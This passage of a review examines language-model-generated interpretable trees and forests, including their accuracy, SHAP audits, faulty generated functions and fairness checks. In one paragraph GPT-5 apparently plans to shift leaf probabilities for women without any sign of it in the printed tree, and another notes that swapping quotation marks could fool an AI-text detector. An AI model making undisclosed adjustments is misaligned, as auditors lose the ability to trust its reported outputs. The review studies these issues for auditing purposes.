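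The version with GPT-4o mini had the lowest error in win probability but was poor at choosing moves. To choose a move, it compares positions that differ by only one move, so functions that can distinguish a won game from a lost one may still be too coarse to separate them.

On images, the functions added little accuracy. The best LeaPR model classified 96.9% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 95.6% for a forest that used the raw pixels and 98.8% for the best network. On Fashion-MNIST it reached 88.5%, about the same as Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's single tree with 11 tests on neural features.

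But the functions are much easier to explain than those neural features. At a leaf with mostly 5s and 8s, the winning function counts the loose ends of the pen strokes, which separates the two digits because a 5 has loose ends and an 8 is made of closed loops. GPT-5 mini proposed this function without seeing any images, since D-ID3 gives it only the class names in image tasks.

LeaPR did best at detecting AI-written text, with an F1 score of 98.8. Ghostbuster, a detector that uses language models, scored 99.0.

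### Readable functions in an unreadable forest

Poesia and Sampaio describe LeaPR's features and predictions as easy to inspect and understand. This is fair for many individual functions. A chess model can contain 50,000 lines of code, or about 50 lines per function if it uses the maximum of 1,000 functions. Shapiro's limit of one screen of code per attribute would allow functions of roughly that size.

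But Shapiro also allowed no more than seven attributes per tree and gave every tree a name. A LeaPR prediction combines 500 paths with up to 50 tests each, so checking a prediction by hand could take 25,000 comparisons, and the paths are not organized into a hierarchy of named ideas. An auditor who spent two minutes on each of 1,000 functions would need 33 hours to read them all, and would still not know how the forest combines them.

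Poesia and Sampaio therefore interpret the forest with SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP divides the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output among the features. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. In other words, SHAP reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages the changes over every possible order.

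Suppose a detector gives an average text a 0.50 probability of being AI-written, but gives one text 0.90. Revealing that text's quotation marks first raises the probability to 0.70, and revealing its parentheses then raises it to 0.90. In the opposite order, the parentheses raise it to 0.60 and the quotation marks to 0.90. The quotation marks add 0.20 in the first order and 0.30 in the second, so they are credited with the average, 0.25. The parentheses add 0.20 and 0.10, so they are credited with 0.15.

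The scores show which features mattered, but not the thresholds or how the features worked together. An applicant who wants to know what would change a decision would learn less from the scores than from a path in a small tree.

### Two audits that found something

SHAP works better with LeaPR than with most opaque models because each feature has a description. Poesia and Sampaio first applied SHAP to the AI-text detector, using a sample of 150 training texts. Two of the three most important features concerned types of quotation mark, and the third measured how much of the text was inside parentheses.

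Human texts usually had either all curly or all straight quotation marks, perhaps because of the settings on the writer's device, while AI-written texts often mixed the two. Nearly all the texts with more than 10% of their characters in parentheses were by people.

This finding is useful for understanding the dataset, but it also shows a weakness in the detector. Replacing every curly quotation mark in an AI-written text with a straight one could make the text look more human according to the quotation-mark functions.

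The second audit used Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land birds and water birds in which some birds appear against the wrong background. The model classified all the land birds on land backgrounds correctly, but only 84% of those on water backgrounds. Poesia and Sampaio looked at the first land bird it had mistaken for a water bird. The most important function measured how colourful the centre of the image was, and the descriptions of the next two mentioned vegetation. The language model had also written functions meant to describe the bird, such as one for warm colours in the centre, but the forest did not use them.

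The drop in accuracy is good evidence that the model relied on backgrounds. The function names are weaker evidence than they seem, because both "vegetation" functions measure colours in the centre of the picture, where the bird is likely to be, and a green bird could also affect them. An auditor could check by placing the same bird on several backgrounds and comparing the functions' values. The auditor would also have to look beyond these three functions, because their SHAP scores add up to only 0.116, or about 12 percentage points if the scores are in units of probability.

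### When the description doesn't match the code

The language model writes both the function and its description, and D-ID3 keeps a function if it splits the cases well, whether or not the description is accurate. Several of the functions that Poesia and Sampaio print do something different from what a reader would expect:

| Description, shortened | What the code computes |
|---|---|
| Proportion of first-person pronouns | The share of words such as "me" and "my", but never "I", because it converts the text to lower case and then looks for a capital "I" |
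| Proportion of text in the passive voice | How often a form of "be" comes before any other word, so "was happy" counts |
| Attackers near each king | Attackers of the king's own square, so the result is zero unless a king is in check |
| Number of squares each colour attacks | White's number divided by one more than Black's |

The third function had the lowest importance of the ten chess functions printed with it, probably because kings are seldom in check.

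These errors can make a path misleading. One printed path from the AI-text task tests for "passive voice" twice in a row, although neither function distinguishes a passive verb from "was happy". A chess path requires the number of attacked squares to be greater than 0.650, which would be true of almost any position if it were a count. In the code, the condition means that White attacks at least about two thirds as many squares as Black. The errors can also affect later tests, because D-ID3 shows the language model the descriptions on the path, not the code.

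LeaPR's automatic checks don't catch such mistakes, because all four functions run normally and return finite numbers. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for studying DNA and other nucleotide sequences, also rejects functions that return the same value for every case. That check would catch a pronoun counter that looked only for "I", but not the one in the table, which still counts "me" and "my". SeqMaestro gives the language model one chance to repair a faulty function before discarding it.

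An auditor can find these errors by running each function on small examples with known answers. "I lost my map" has four words, two of which are on the function's list of pronouns, so the function should return 0.5, but it returns 0.25. An auditor might need thousands of card pairs to find out what a neural test like rel_rank detects, but can find this fault with one sentence and its cause by reading the code. A language model could write such examples for all 1,000 functions, though a person should check the expected answers, because the model may repeat the mistake it made when writing the function. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini.

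Correcting the code is riskier than correcting the description, which leaves every prediction unchanged. Training set the forest's thresholds using the faulty values, so if the function starts counting "I", some texts will cross a threshold for no good reason. Anyone who repairs a function needs to retrain the forest.

*Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) uses code tests in a single tree rather than a forest. Each node runs one function and compares the result with a threshold. SeqMaestro's decision trees have limited depth and more than 1% of the training data in every leaf, so each tree has at most 99 leaves. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) has a language model write a complete rule-based classifier.

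### Small trees over ordinary tables

When the data are already in a table with meaningful columns, a language model can help build a tree without writing hundreds of functions. In *Talking Trees*, GPT-5 builds one tree in up to 20 rounds. In each round, it writes code to examine the data or change the tree, then reads the result. Each tree takes at most ten minutes and costs at most $0.30.

On 17 datasets with at most 2,500 rows, GPT-5's trees averaged about 21 leaves and a depth of 5.8, while CART trees with tuned settings averaged about 80 leaves. GPT-5's trees also predicted better than the tuned CART trees on 16 of the 17 datasets in the main results, although the count is 15 in the paper's appendix. Some of the differences were tiny, and opaque models still predicted better on most datasets. On a marketing dataset, for example, GPT-5's tree had an AUC of 0.820, compared with 0.799 for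 tuned CART and 0.907 for XGBoost, an opaque model that combines many trees.

Besides simple thresholds on the original columns, the tests can use new columns that the language model proposes. For data on attendance at fitness classes, GPT-5 proposed new columns for weekend classes and for "intense" classes, which it defined as cycling and high-intensity interval training. A reader would need that definition to understand a test on "intense".

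*Talking Trees* also keeps a record of the model's reasoning, which people can check for bias. This record can contain information missing from the tree. In one experiment, the researchers asked GPT-5 to make income predictions as gender-neutral as possible. It removed marital status because it was closely related to gender. It also planned to raise the predicted probabilities by 2 to 8 percentage points at leaves where most people were women. If it had made this change, the printed tree would have shown the adjusted probabilities with no sign that they differed from the data.

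On a dataset about school performance, the largest gap between a gender group's rate of positive predictions and the average rate fell from 9.9% to 6.9% after the request for fairness. But when the researchers also looked at parents' education, which the request had not mentioned, they found that the largest gap had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. An auditor would have to calculate each group's rate, because reading the tree wouldn't show it.

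### When the thresholds come from the model's own knowledge

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, rely even more on the language model's prior knowledge. Their method, LLMT, is for tasks with only a few labelled examples. It first gives the model the column names and descriptions, but no rows of data, and asks for at least ten rules such as "glucose below 140", each with a confidence score. At each node, LLMT takes the highest-confidence rules and picks the one that gives the lowest Gini impurity on the labelled examples. Finally, the model reviews the path to each leaf and can change the leaf's class if it gives another class a probability above 0.7.

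With two examples per class, LLMT averaged 75.3% accuracy on eight datasets, compared with 63.7% for CART. The advantage shrinks as the number of examples grows. On a dataset of nursery school applications, LLMT scored 76.2% and CART 60.2% with six examples in total, but both scored about 78% with twelve.

The diabetes tree that Qiu and colleagues print has a single test, whether glucose is below 125. LLMT's accuracy on this dataset was 77.0% for every training sample of 8, 16 or 32 examples, which suggests that it kept finding the same rule. The threshold seems to come from general medical knowledge, since doctors diagnose diabetes at 126 mg/dL in a fasting blood test. But glucose in this dataset was measured two hours after a sugary drink, and the diagnostic cut-off for that test is 200. The rule is easy to read and predicts fairly well, but a doctor could easily misunderstand why it uses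 125.

Because the models rely on names, an inaccurate column name or description could substantially reduce accuracy. When Qiu and colleagues hid the names and asked language models to classify cases directly, accuracy fell in 22 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 20 percentage points.

Letting the model change the leaves' labels raised accuracy by about 8% on the diabetes data and 2% on spam. A leaf can then predict "no" even when most of its training examples were "yes", so the printed tree would be easier to audit if it marked the changed labels.

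In *FORESTLLM*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) also have a language model choose the splits and leaf labels, but they combine the trees into a forest. They call the result interpretable, although a reader again has to combine the votes of many trees.

Neither *Talking Trees* nor Qiu and colleagues test their claims about interpretability on readers. Qiu and colleagues compare trees by number of nodes and Gini impurity, which would be just as low if the columns had no names. Their depth-3 trees have at most eight leaves, within the range Piltaver and colleagues tested with people. The average tree in *Talking Trees* has nearly twice as many leaves as the largest tree in that study.
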